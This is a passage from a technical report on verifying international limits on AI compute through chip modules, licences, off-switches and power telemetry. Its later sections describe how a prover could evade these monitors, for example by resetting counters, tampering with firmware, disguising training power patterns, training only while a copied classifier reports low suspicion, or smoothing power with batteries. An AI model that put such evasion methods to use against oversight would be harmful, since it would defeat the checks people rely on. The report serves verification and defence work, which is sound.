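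Resets are a better reason than wrapping to read the counter often. If the counter returns to zero when the accelerator resets, a prover could run work all day, reset the accelerator just before a daily reading, and erase the day's count. With readings every second, each reset hides at most one second of work, which is less time than the reset takes. The module should also record each reset, because otherwise it cannot distinguish a reset from a wrap.

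The module's running total has to be wider than the counter. A 64-bit total would also overflow in five hours, but a 96-bit total would last 2.5 million years at the same rate.

### Choosing what to count

An agreement that limits operations has to define an operation, because accelerators work much faster in some number formats than in others. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) lists NVIDIA's peak rates for the A100, the H100's predecessor, as 19.5 trillion operations per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 312 trillion in 16-bit and 624 trillion in 8-bit integer arithmetic. At these rates, a counter that ignored the format would count 32 times as many operations in a second of 8-bit work as in a second of 32-bit work. If the accelerator kept a separate counter for each format, the module could multiply each count by an agreed weight and add up the results, which takes a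 few multiplications per reading.

Clock cycles are a simpler unit. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, prefers them because every AI chip can count them and they track how long someone used the chip. AI chips probably also contain several clocks, so comparing their counts might expose tampering.

An accelerator's cycle count gives an upper bound on the number of operations it performed. With a 1.7 GHz clock and a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, an accelerator performs at most about 590,000 operations per cycle, so the bound is 590,000 times the cycle count. The bound can be well above the actual number. If a training run keeps the accelerator at 40 per cent of its peak, the bound is two and a half times the number of operations performed.

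The module could also estimate the work from the programs (kernels) that the accelerator runs. Most of the work in training a neural network is matrix multiplication, and multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes about 2mkn operations. If the module knows the matrix sizes, it can calculate the number of operations and compare it with the counter. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that each accelerator runs ten kernels per second and that each kernel takes 1 kB to describe. Even at 1,000 kernels per second, if the module spent 10,000 cycles on each, the calculation would use 5 per cent of the reference module's clock cycles. The descriptions would total 1 MB/s, which is more than the management bus can carry but easily within PCIe's capacity. The method works only if the module receives a true account of what the accelerator ran.

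### Counting across many accelerators

If a limit applies to everything a data centre does, the verifier can add up the modules' totals, and one reading from each of 100,000 modules comes to 800 kB. Limits on individual models are harder to check because the verifier needs to know which operations contributed to which model. Ansari gives 10²⁵ operations as the point above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A fleet of 100,000 modules can perform that many in 28 hours, so a site that spends most of its time answering users' questions would pass the limit within two days without training anything.

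Declarations alone would leave room for cheating. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who claims to use 20 per cent of a data centre for training and the rest for running finished models, when the whole site is training one large model. A developer could also present successive stages of one large run as several unrelated smaller runs. They propose that operation counts travel with the data, so that any result carries a record of all the work that could have influenced it. An interlock at each accelerator keeps a log of operations, and the process has four steps:

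1. Every accelerator is switched off long enough to clear its memory, and then switched on again.
2. Each interlock creates a new session identifier for itself and sets its own operation count to zero.
3. Whenever an accelerator sends data to another, its interlock puts its entire log in front of the data.
4. The receiving interlock adds any sources that are new to it, and for each source it already knows, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

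The log lists every source separately to avoid double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If the interlocks passed on only a total, A would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A's log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. When data leaves the cluster, a signed certificate includes the whole log, so someone who later combines two results can count their shared sources only once.

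An accelerator may keep working while it sends a long stream of data, so the log at the start of the stream could be out of date by the time the last byte leaves. Petrie and Aarne propose adding an allowance for this extra work in advance and halting the stream if the work exceeds it. With one-second readings, the allowance has to cover at least one second of work, or 10¹⁵ operations per accelerator. For 100,000 accelerators, that could inflate the total by 10²⁰ operations, or one millionth of a 10²⁶ limit. The error does not build up as data circulates, because the interlocks keep the highest count instead of adding counts together.

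A prover could still hide earlier operations from the count by saving a partly trained model, taking it out of the cluster and bringing it back as fresh data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that interlocks hash incoming data, so that an auditor can later confirm that the hash matches human-produced data. Alternatively, interlocks could accept only data whose hash was recorded some months earlier. If the system halts each run at 10²⁶ operations and imposes a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ would take about two and a half years in delays alone. Interlocks could freely admit small amounts of unexplained data if the log tracked the total.

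A mature-node module is too slow for much of this. Each log entry takes about 28 bytes, so Petrie and Aarne estimate 30 MB for a million sources, which they consider insignificant beside the gigabytes that accelerators exchange. The reference module would need 38 milliseconds to move such a log across its bus. If merging each entry took 20 cycles, merging the whole log would take another 0.1 seconds, so the module could handle about seven logs a second. If each log covered only 100,000 accelerators, it could handle about 70 a second. Accelerators in a training run may exchange messages far more often than that. Petrie and Aarne mention that intermediate devices could shorten the log by summarising groups of counts. Even so, the device that attaches the log has to sit on the data path and run at line rate. A slow module could supply the local count and sign the final certificate, but the verifier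 would have to trust faster hardware to attach the right log to the right data.

### Licences for a set amount of work

Offline licensing enforces a limit by letting an accelerator work only while it holds a valid licence, a signed permission for a certain period or amount of computation. It is called "offline" because the accelerator can check the licence without a live connection to the regulator. The 2024 RAND report and an earlier report by Aarne, Fist and Withers set out the general idea, and Petrie's firmware design gives the details.

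Each licence in Petrie's design is a small file containing a licence number, the identity of one chip and an allowance of clock cycles. His example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last 6.8 days at 1.7 GHz. When the chip starts, it looks for a licence that names it, has a higher number than any it has used, grants a sensible allowance and carries the regulator's signature. It records the number as used and adds the allowance to its meter, which counts down. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. Owners can load several in advance to avoid interruptions, but they lose the rest of the current one when the power goes off.

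The record of used licences is a weak point, because a prover who can restore an older copy of the memory can use the same licence again. Petrie suggests storing the record in fuses that the chip can blow but never restore. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. If it had 100 and blew one per licence, with each licence covering 10¹⁵ cycles, it would run out of fuses in under two years, so each licence would have to cover more work. Alternatively, the chip could issue a random number at start-up that the licence must contain, so it would not need to remember old licences.

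A verification module could take over this work from the accelerator's firmware by checking the licence, keeping the allowance in its own memory and reading the accelerator's counter. With suitable circuits, checking a signature takes milliseconds, so even hourly renewals would take little of the module's time. To renew licences hourly for 100,000 accelerators, the authority would have to issue about 28 per second.

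Intel On Demand, a commercial system that unlocks features of Intel's processors, is a precedent for combining licences with meters. Its documentation describes hardware that can attest to both a "state certificate" and a "meter certificate", which shows that a mass-market chip can include the basic parts. But a customer who wants to avoid a fee is a much weaker opponent than a state with physical control of the hardware.

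In the RAND scheme, as Ansari describes it, an accelerator whose licence expires falls back to 1 per cent of its normal performance instead of halting. It can then still save its work and request a new licence, but a large fleet could still do a lot of computation at that speed. For example, 100,000 accelerators throttled to 10¹³ operations per second each would together perform 10²⁵ operations in 116 days. A strict limit on computation therefore requires halting the accelerators, or at least slowing them much further while still letting them communicate with the licensing authority.

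### How far a slow module lets the work overrun

A module that reads the counter once a second may notice up to a second late that the accelerator has reached its limit:

overshoot = operations per second × delay

If one accelerator stops a second late, it performs an extra 10¹⁵ operations, or one part in 10¹⁰ of a 10²⁵ budget. If 100,000 accelerators share the budget and all stop a second late, the overshoot is 10²⁰ operations, or one part in 100,000. The module can avoid this overshoot by stopping the accelerator when less than one second's work remains. It could also give a minute's warning, with 6 × 10¹⁶ operations left, so that the developer can save the model.

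Licence length matters more if the verifier wants to stop a fleet in an emergency. The verifier can refuse to renew licences, but the accelerators will keep running on the ones they have. With Petrie's example licence of 10¹⁵ cycles, 100,000 accelerators that had just renewed could perform up to 5.9 × 10²⁵ more operations, about six times the 10²⁵ budget. Daily licences would allow up to 8.6 × 10²⁴ more operations, and hourly ones up to 3.6 × 10²³. Any licences a developer has stockpiled would add to these figures. To prevent stockpiling, Petrie proposes issuing new licences only after the chip attests that it has used the old ones.

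Short licences make accidental shutdowns more likely. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, recommends licences that last for days, so that if a network connection breaks, someone has time to restore it or deliver licences another way before lawful work stops. Longer licences can also let work continue for longer after an order to stop, so the verifier has to weigh that risk against the interruptions, whatever the module's clock speed.

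### When the accelerator misreports its work

The counter is part of the accelerator, which the verifier may not trust. Ansari considers existing performance counters the weakest of three approaches to metering against a determined opponent, because firmware can access them and they were built for debugging. Modified firmware could report a lower number, pause the counter during part of a run, or leave out some kinds of operation. A prover could also tamper with the wires between the counter and the module. Reading the counter faster would not prevent any of this. Missing 10 per cent of a 10²⁵-operation run would leave 10²⁴ operations uncounted, 10,000 times the one-second overshoot for the whole fleet.

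The throttle has the same problem. If the accelerator's firmware ignores the module's command to stop, the module can only record the violation. Petrie's firmware paper lists disabling the halting mechanism as a possible attack and says the defence depends on how the chip implements the mechanism. Petrie aims to make cheating difficult across thousands of chips, and accepts that an attacker with expensive equipment might defeat the system on some of them.

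One response is to embed the meter and the switch too deeply in the accelerator for anyone to remove. Petrie's 2025 design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls an essential function, such as routing data or performing additions, and disables it whenever the block's own allowance is zero. The allowance starts at zero and, once topped up, falls by one with each operation. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would occupy about 0.5 per cent of an H100's area.

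A slow module could relay the blocks' messages, because the blocks do the fast work themselves. Each block issues a 16-byte random number and needs a signed licence in return. For 10,000 blocks with 64-byte signatures, the random numbers and signatures total 800 kB, which the management bus can carry in 6.4 seconds. The module would not have to be trustworthy, because the blocks check the signatures.

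However, the design gives up the main advantage of an old manufacturing process. Petrie points out that a leading-edge chip's circuits are hard for an attacker to edit because their features are smaller than most editing tools can resolve. The small features also make the blocks hard to inspect. Petrie proposes auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips. He also counts states that help design or manufacture chips among the most capable attackers. In a treaty between rival states, the manufacturer may well be in the country whose computing the others want to check.

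The verifier can also compare the counter with other measurements. Petrie's firmware paper suggests redundant meters and says a mismatch should have a consequence, such as the loss of the remaining allowance. Comparisons within the accelerator help only if the prover cannot falsify all the numbers together. Power draw is a more independent check because a sensor outside the chip can measure it.

The module can also use its own clock to limit how much computation the accelerator could have done, without relying on the accelerator. An accelerator with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second can perform at most 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations in 24 hours, whatever its counter reads. The verifier needs to know only the accelerator's peak speed and how long it had power. The counter is then used to show that the accelerator did less than this maximum, so a false reading helps the prover only if the agreement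 gives credit for idle or inefficient time.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) applies compute accounting to whole data centres in a similar way. The verifier confirms as much of the declared work as possible, then checks whether enough unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a 10²⁵-operation run needs at least 2.8 million chip-hours. A fleet of 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year, so the verifier would have to account for about 99.7 per cent of them to rule out such a run. Meeting this demanding standard does not require reading any counter quickly.

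### Cutting the power or clock from outside

If the module controls the accelerator's power supply, the accelerator's firmware can't prevent a shutdown. The module would send a signal to a switch or voltage regulator on the circuit board, rather than carry the current itself. For safety, the regulator should supply power only while that signal continues, so that the accelerator shuts down if the module fails or loses its licence. The signal carries almost no data, and a delay of a few milliseconds makes no practical difference.

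The module can also use this switch to determine when the accelerator has power, which it needs to calculate the upper limit on the accelerator's work. Baker and colleagues note that measuring the power of individual AI chips precisely may require a new component between each chip and its power supply, and thousands of them for a large site. If a verifier installs these components, they would be a good place to put the switches.

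The module could also stop the accelerator's clock by interrupting the slower external signal from which accelerators typically derive it. This might leave the memory powered so that work could resume sooner. But it is probably easier to bypass than cutting power, because a prover could supply a replacement clock signal with a small circuit, while a hidden power supply for a data-centre accelerator has to deliver hundreds of watts. Some chips may also be able to run from an internal oscillator.

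Both methods need physical protection. A prover who can reach the circuit board could wire around the switch, so the enclosure has to cover the switch, the accelerator and the wiring between them. Petrie and Aarne distinguish two levels of protection. An enclosure that shows signs of tampering is enough if the verifier only needs to learn about a violation. Guaranteeing that the accelerator will stop in future requires an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator when someone breaks in, because a state prepared to break the agreement openly would not care about leaving signs.

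Automatic shutdown also makes the module's reliability important. If 1 per cent of modules failed each year, a fleet of 100,000 would have 1,000 failures a year, or almost three a day. In a training run where all the accelerators work in step, each failure could halt the run until the operator replaces the accelerator or restarts without it. A second module could take over, but both sides would then have another device to inspect.

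People can stop computation at a whole site without any special chip by cutting its power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats this as the last resort when monitoring leaves doubt. Collecting all the chips in known facilities makes it possible to cut their power from a single point. This method is reliable, but it also stops permitted work, and someone has to confirm that the power stays off.

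### How close metering is to working

Ansari rates on-chip metering and built-in off-switches as "requires R&D", the third of four levels, which covers ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. According to Ansari, governments can already require developers to report or register large training runs, but licences that the chip itself enforces still need research. Ansari rates the technology for remote shutdown as "requires R&D" and the politics as "speculative", because many states would object to giving others the power to disable their computers.

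Estimates of how long these mechanisms would take to introduce vary with the level of security. Petrie thought in 2024 that manufacturers could add offline licensing to existing chips within a year through a firmware update, since the H100 appeared to have the necessary features. Aarne and colleagues, cited by Ansari, estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, which would then take four more years to become widespread. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Ansari suggests adapting existing counters for domestic rules, where operators cooperate, and using a separate processor in a protected enclosure for agreements between states.

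Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements and find off-switches in four, firmware-based licensing in three and limits on an accelerator's speed or number formats in two. They do not rate metering separately. They think inspectors, cameras, measurements and on-chip mechanisms together are enough to keep declared facilities within the rules, largely because the power can always be cut if the rest fails. They worry more about hidden facilities, which become harder to find as the computation needed for a dangerous model falls.

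## Reading power and clock telemetry

A counter inside the accelerator is only as reliable as the firmware that reports it, so a verifier will also want measurements from outside the chip. Every operation uses energy, and a sensor on the power cable can measure the supply without relying on the accelerator's software. Petrie and Aarne mention a power-measurement prototype as one way to retrofit a monitoring processor to existing accelerators. The readings could help a verifier recognise what kind of work an accelerator is doing and check how much. A mature-node module can collect them using very little of its capacity, but interpreting them is much harder, particularly if the prover disguises its work.

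### From the power cable to the module

The measuring chain starts with a current sensor. One option is a shunt, a small resistor in the supply line whose voltage is proportional to the current. Another is a Rogowski coil, a loop around the cable that responds to changes in its magnetic field. A filter then removes frequencies too high for the rest of the chain to handle. An analogue-to-digital converter measures the filtered voltage at regular intervals and sends each value, called a sample, to the module as a number.

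Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a Rogowski coil around the supply cables of an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe. The probe produces 50 millivolts per ampere, so a 10-ampere swing appears as half a volt. It cannot measure average power because it does not respond to changes slower than 34 Hz. To measure energy, a verifier would need a shunt or similar sensor and a voltage reading, because power is current multiplied by voltage.

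The module's converter can represent only frequencies up to half its sampling rate. Anything faster shows up falsely as a slower signal, an effect called aliasing. In a large training run, for example, the accelerators calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power, repeating this cycle about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that a meter taking one sample per second would record a 0.9 Hz cycle as 0.1 Hz. Averaging each reading over one second would also hide a 1 Hz cycle, because every reading would cover both phases.

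The filter before the converter prevents aliasing. Kimpson's H200 recordings had no such filter. Aliased signals added at most 0.32 per cent to the recorded variation during training, but when the accelerator was idle they may have been up to 13 times as large as the genuine variation.

Even one million 16-bit samples per second is only 2 MB/s, or 0.25 per cent of what the reference module's bus can carry. The table assumes 16-bit samples throughout.

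| Measurement | Samples per second | Data rate | Module cycles per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 current (Gargiulo and Kulp) | 10 million | 20 MB/s | 20 |
| Round-number example | 1 million | 2 MB/s | 200 |
| H200 current (Kimpson) | 199,808 | 0.4 MB/s | 1,000 |
| Slowest useful data-centre meter (Kimpson and colleagues) | 2 | 4 bytes/s | 100 million |

If a fleet of 100,000 modules each forwarded 0.4 MB/s of raw data, the verifier would receive 40 GB/s. Kimpson's analysis reduces each five-second window to 25 numbers, or 100 bytes at four bytes each. If the modules sent only these numbers, the verifier would receive 2 MB/s.

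### The accelerator's own reports

NVIDIA's accelerators already report their power draw through a software interface called NVML. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) read nine values from it once per second, including power, temperature, two clock speeds and memory use, without measurably slowing the accelerator. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, NVML updates its values tens of times per second, so an external probe can sample hundreds of thousands of times more often, though it measures only one quantity.

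NVML's accuracy is also uncertain. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* used the energy counter of an A100, for which NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure. The study assumed an error of ±5 per cent, the figure NVIDIA's documentation gives for much older chips.

The larger difference is in what the verifier must trust. NVML readings pass through software that the operator controls, and Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator could invent them or replay readings from a permitted workload. Rahman and Tajdari therefore make their results conditional on new protections in the accelerator. The path from the counters to the monitoring program must resist tampering, the hardware must sign the readings together with a fresh challenge, and secure boot must protect the program. A slow module could check those signatures, but the verifier would still have to trust the accelerator.

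A verifier that uses an external sensor has to trust the sensor, its wiring and its position. Kimpson's probe covered the H200's main supply cables but missed the current the chip draws through its PCIe slot. A prover could exploit such a gap by supplying extra power along a route the sensor does not cover. Gargiulo and Kulp expect a probe to need protection against tampering and probably continuous on-site monitoring. If the module receives both sets of readings, it can compare them, and a difference larger than the known errors would be a reason to inspect.

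### Counting a clock

An accelerator's main clock runs at 1 to 2 GHz, too fast for the reference module to count directly. A divider inside the accelerator can produce one pulse for every 1,024 clock cycles, so a 2 GHz clock gives 1,953,125 pulses per second. The module counts the pulses for a fixed time, set by its own reference oscillator, and multiplies the count by 1,024.

The count can be off by one pulse, which is about 1 kHz, or half a part per million. The oscillator is likely to cause a larger error. If it is off by 20 parts per million, the result is off by 40 kHz. Over one millisecond the module would count about 1,953 pulses, which still gives a resolution of 0.05 per cent. One four-byte reading per millisecond produces 4 kB/s of data.

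A clock reading does not show how busy the accelerator is, because the clock keeps running when the arithmetic circuits are idle. It also doesn't show what kind of work they are doing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* tested 60 combinations of number format, data values and data location on an A100. The clock stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 MHz, while the energy per operation varied by a factor of 25.

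The clock reading still helps interpret the power reading, because on a given chip the clock speed indicates the supply voltage, and the energy per operation rises with the square of that voltage.

It is difficult to get a clock signal that the verifier can trust, because the divider belongs to the accelerator and the prover could connect the module to a different signal. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* considers three alternatives: signed clock reports from the chip, a rule that the facility must lock its clocks, and an antenna that picks up the clock's radio emissions. It concludes that none can be deployed today. An antenna would also need analogue circuits to lower the signal to a frequency that a slow module can count.

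### Recognising training

Training and inference (running a finished model) draw power in different patterns. Inference passes data forward through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, and an optimiser update, which makes the changes. Gargiulo and Kulp found the update was the easiest part to recognise. It mostly moves data to and from memory, so the accelerator's power dips while it runs.

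Four studies from 2026 tested whether power or related readings can reveal training.

| Study | Hardware | Readings | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | nine NVIDIA GPU models | the GPU's own reports, 1 per second | 98.2% accuracy | 3.06% of windows without training |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | one H200 | current probe, 10 million per second | 97% accuracy | counted in the accuracy figure |
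| Kimpson | one H200 | current probe, 199,808 per second | all 188 hidden episodes | one in 8.8 hours |
| Kimpson and colleagues | simulated data centre | facility power meter, at least 2 per second | at least 96% of undisguised training | set at 1% of five-minute windows |

Rahman and Tajdari trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees that vote, on labelled examples, as did Gargiulo and Kulp. Rahman and Tajdari had 1,404 recordings, mostly from data-centre GPUs. Their classifier worked almost perfectly on undisguised workloads from a GPU model left out of its training data, provided that the data included the other eight models. Its false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent is more worrying. With 30-second windows, that would mean between three and four false alarms per hour on each accelerator doing permitted work, if the errors were spread evenly.

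Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, and tested the classifier at several sampling rates on models it had not seen. Accuracy was 96.6 per cent at 9.8 million samples per second and 94.6 per cent at 38,000, with a low of 92.1 per cent at an intermediate rate. Nearly all the useful signal lies below 20 kHz, so a verifier loses little by using a much slower converter. The inference recordings covered only prompt reading, not text generation, which is a large part of what a deployed model does.

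Kimpson instead used a signature check, which needs no examples of training. The operator declares its workloads, and the verifier records the accelerator's current while it runs them. Software learns the patterns in these recordings and flags anything different. Kimpson's declared workloads were generating text, reading prompts and idling. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 95 per cent of the five-second windows in a second set of recordings fell below it. To prevent a single odd window from triggering an alarm, the monitor raised one only when three of five successive windows, taken one second apart, were above the threshold.

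On the test day, the H200 alternated between declared inference and hidden training in episodes of 5 to 240 seconds. The monitor detected all 188 usable episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, although 47 of them began while an alarm was already active. In separate recordings, the check flagged at least 99.9 per cent of training windows under five kinds of disguise, including running training beside inference as a second process.

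The false-alarm result is limited because the accelerator was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours and generated text for less than half an hour. There were no alarms during text generation, but the true rate could still be as high as 6.3 per hour at 95 per cent confidence. Even one false alarm per 8.8 hours would mean about 11,000 per hour across 100,000 accelerators. A verifier looking for large training runs might wait for simultaneous alarms on many accelerators, but Kimpson tested only one accelerator, running a small model of 168 million parameters.

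An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared. Undeclared test programs that did no AI work kept the monitor in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time. The operator must therefore declare everything it runs, and the verifier must record all of it. The recordings must come from more than one session, because in an exploratory test, a check based on one session flagged 29 per cent of the same declared work on other days.

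The obvious attack is for the prover to train a model while the verifier is recording, because the check may then learn to accept training. Kimpson added 18 windows of training (90 seconds) to the 340 windows that set the threshold. The monitor then missed every window of the best-hidden run but raised no extra alarms on declared work, so nothing looked wrong. It still caught more than 99 per cent of undisguised training, so a simple test with an obvious training run would not have exposed the problem. Inspectors would have to witness the recordings and test the monitor with realistic hidden workloads.

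A classifier trained elsewhere avoids this attack but may not suit the workloads it monitors. Kimpson refitted two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on their data and applied them to the new recordings. The version trained without disguised examples missed the best-hidden run entirely. The version trained with them detected that run but also classified every window of permitted prompt reading as training.

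Kimpson and colleagues studied the use of a single power meter to monitor a whole data centre. Their detector looks for the roughly once-per-second training cycle and follows it as its frequency drifts. The meter must take at least two samples per second and average each reading over no more than half a second. All the results come from simulated power traces, because measurements from large facilities are proprietary, and the team had to devise its own model of inference. Other periodic loads can trigger the detector. Large batches of inference may repeat on a similar cycle, and a power-management loop on a real A100 produced a signal at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz.

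### Whether the module can run the analysis

For the current-probe studies, most of the calculation is in splitting the signal into its frequencies. The standard method, the fast Fourier transform, takes about seven basic steps per sample if the module works in blocks of 16,384 samples. Suppose each step takes 40 cycles in software:

7 steps × 40 cycles = 280 cycles per sample

At Kimpson's sampling rate, this would use 28 per cent of the reference module's clock cycles. At one million samples per second, the module has only 200 cycles for each sample, so it would fall behind even though its bus is almost empty. At Gargiulo and Kulp's full rate, software would be 14 times too slow. A dedicated circuit that completes one step per cycle would keep up, but sampling 38,000 times per second in software is simpler and uses about 5 per cent of the cycles.

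Classifying the result takes little time. Kimpson's check uses 500 decision trees, each with at most eight levels at the software library's default settings, so a window takes about 4,000 comparisons. At 20 cycles per comparison, that is 80,000 cycles per second. Storage is more of a constraint, because the trees could fill about 2 MB, which is probably more than a simple security chip has. The module could keep them in an external memory chip and use its hash core to check, in about 10 milliseconds, that nobody has changed them. Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings per second need very little processing, but their 400 trees have no depth limit and could take up more space.

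The data-centre detector is the easiest to run. Each five-minute trace has 6,000 samples at the study's standard rate of 20 per second. Measuring the strength of 23 frequencies in 36 overlapping segments takes about 530,000 multiplications and additions, and finding the best path through them takes about 18,500 comparisons. Even at 100 cycles per operation, the module would be busy less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

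These estimates cover only the monitoring. Building the classifier and setting its threshold need an ordinary computer, which the parties would have to trust or check. No one has yet shown that a small module's simpler arithmetic would preserve the classifier's accuracy. Kimpson's margins are thin, with declared work scoring 0.39 to 0.68 and training and other undeclared work scoring 0.66 to 0.71.

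### Why power does not give a count of operations

Measuring how much work an accelerator did is harder than recognising the type of work. A busy accelerator can be using a small or large share of its peak arithmetic speed. The speed of text generation, for example, depends mainly on how fast the chip can read its memory, so much of its arithmetic hardware may be idle. If one workload uses 1 per cent of the peak and another uses 90 per cent, the second does 90 times as many operations per hour, but its power draw will not be 90 times as high. Baker and colleagues list estimating a workload's best achievable utilisation, and the power draw that goes with it, as an open research problem.

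*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* shows how large the uncertainty is even when the arithmetic circuits are fully occupied. It describes a chip's power as:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The prover controls both the energy per operation and much of the overhead. On the A100, the energy per operation ranged from 0.786 picojoules for 8-bit multiplications of zeros to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit operations on values chosen to switch as many transistors as possible. So 200 joules could power between 10 trillion and 250 trillion operations. The number format accounted for most of the difference, a factor of 13.5. The values being multiplied accounted for a factor of 1.9, and their location in the chip's memory for 4 per cent. The study could not vary the clock, but estimates from general chip physics that doing so would add a factor of about 1.5.

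### Compute accounting

In the version of compute accounting that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier first confirms the prover's declarations, for instance by re-running parts of the work. It then estimates how much power the declared work should have drawn and checks whether the sensor readings are high enough to include any other work. Compute accounting thus avoids converting power directly into operations.

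The room for hidden work depends on how precisely the verifier knows the energy used by the declared work. An A100 running declared work at 42 per cent of its 16-bit capacity performs 131 trillion operations in one second. Each may use anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the data. If the prover uses data that needs the least energy and the verifier has to allow for data that needs the most, 143 joules are unexplained. Uncertainty about the idle power adds another 41 joules. Hidden 8-bit operations can use as little as 0.51 picojoules each, so 184 joules would be enough for about 361 trillion of them, or 1.16 times the number of 16-bit operations the chip could perform in the whole second. The hidden work also fits in the time available, because the A100 runs 8-bit operations at twice the 16-bit rate.

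That figure is a worst case in which everything favours the prover at once. To see what a real attack could achieve, the study ran declared work on data that takes a lot of energy to process, then repeated it on data that takes little and added hidden work until the energy matched. The hidden work reached 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true limit therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, and a power meter alone is a weak check.

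More information narrows the range. Each row of the table adds to the ones above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy that work uses when re-run at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| The hidden work resembles one of two tested language-model workloads | 0.071 |
| The accelerator was active throughout, so its overhead was not that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

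The second row depends on a trusted clock reading. Without one, the prover can run the declared work at a different speed and voltage from the verifier's re-run, and the limit stays at about 1. The re-run needs a trusted cluster of accelerators, since it takes far more computation than any mature-node module can do. The module only adds up the energy and signs the total, which takes a few cycles per sample.

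If 100,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, could hide even a 0.059 share of that peak, they could complete a 10²⁵-operation run in about 20 days. This method would account for 94 per cent of the fleet's chip-hours, short of the 99.7 per cent needed to rule out such a run over a year. The comparison is rough because the measurements come from A100s and the study does not extend its limit to many chips on a shared supply. A real meter on the supply would also pick up losses in power conversion and cooling, which would widen the uncertainty.

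### Shaping the power draw

A prover who knows about the sensor can change the workload to alter its power pattern. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises on all 17 of their models. One splits the optimiser update into small pieces, one slows training down, and one mixes training steps with decoy inference. The fourth also uses decoy inference but trains only a small set of added parameters (a technique called LoRA), so the update takes up about 1 per cent of the recording.

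On the four models for which the study reports slowdowns, the disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. A classifier tested on each disguise after training on the other three caught at least 99 per cent of runs for each of the first three disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent of the diluted LoRA runs. Adding a rule that detects the brief power dip raised the diluted LoRA figure to at least 98 per cent. However, Gargiulo and Kulp designed that rule with this disguise in mind, so its success is weak evidence that it would work against a new disguise.

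Rahman and Tajdari also let the prover study the classifier. In one attack, the prover runs its own copy of the classifier, trains only while the copy's estimated probability of training is below 30 per cent, and switches to other work when the estimate rises above that. Attacks of this kind escaped detection up to 94 per cent of the time. After retraining on some of them, the classifier caught 43 to 87 per cent of those it had not seen.

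This is a particular problem for a module that both sides can inspect, because the prover will know exactly how its classifier works. The verifier could load a secret classifier into an openly designed module, but the prover might refuse for fear that the classifier would extract more than it should. It may be better for the module to sign and store the raw recordings, so that the verifier can apply new classifiers later. At Kimpson's sampling rate, the recordings take up about 35 GB per accelerator per day.

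The data-centre detector was designed on the assumption that the prover knows how it works. Of the eight disguises that Kimpson and colleagues simulated, only varying the amount of work in each training step defeated it often. The most effective version hid 73 per cent of five-minute windows without reducing speed. But it makes training less efficient, because some updates use far more data than they need. In tests with a 30-million-parameter model, the prover needed 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result. Watching for longer also helps the verifier. A full day of readings exposed 87 per cent of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent.

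The prover could also smooth the power supply without changing the workload. A battery or similar store between the meter and the accelerators could discharge during each high-power phase and recharge during each low one, so that the meter registers a steady load. This would not slow training, although the equipment costs money and wastes some energy. Operators may install such systems anyway to protect the electricity grid, so finding one would not prove that the prover is hiding training. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a meter between the store and the accelerators, or on the store itself, because its charging would follow the training cycle.

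A sensor beside each accelerator is harder to shield in this way, but filling the brief dips that reveal an optimiser update takes little energy. A 200-watt dip lasting 50 milliseconds amounts to 10 joules. Capacitors totalling about 0.9 farads would fit inside a server and could supply that energy as their voltage fell from 12 to 11 volts. The tamper-evident enclosure therefore has to cover all the wiring between the sensor and the accelerator.

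## Encrypting and inspecting all traffic on an accelerator's links

An interlock can show what data an accelerator received and where it sent the results, because all of the accelerator's traffic passes through it. Power readings don't show either, though they can suggest that the accelerator is training a model. Handling all that traffic is the hardest job for a slow chip. The reference module is far too slow even for the network traffic, so a mature-node interlock would have to be a much larger chip with many circuits working in parallel.

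### What an interlock sees and where it can sit

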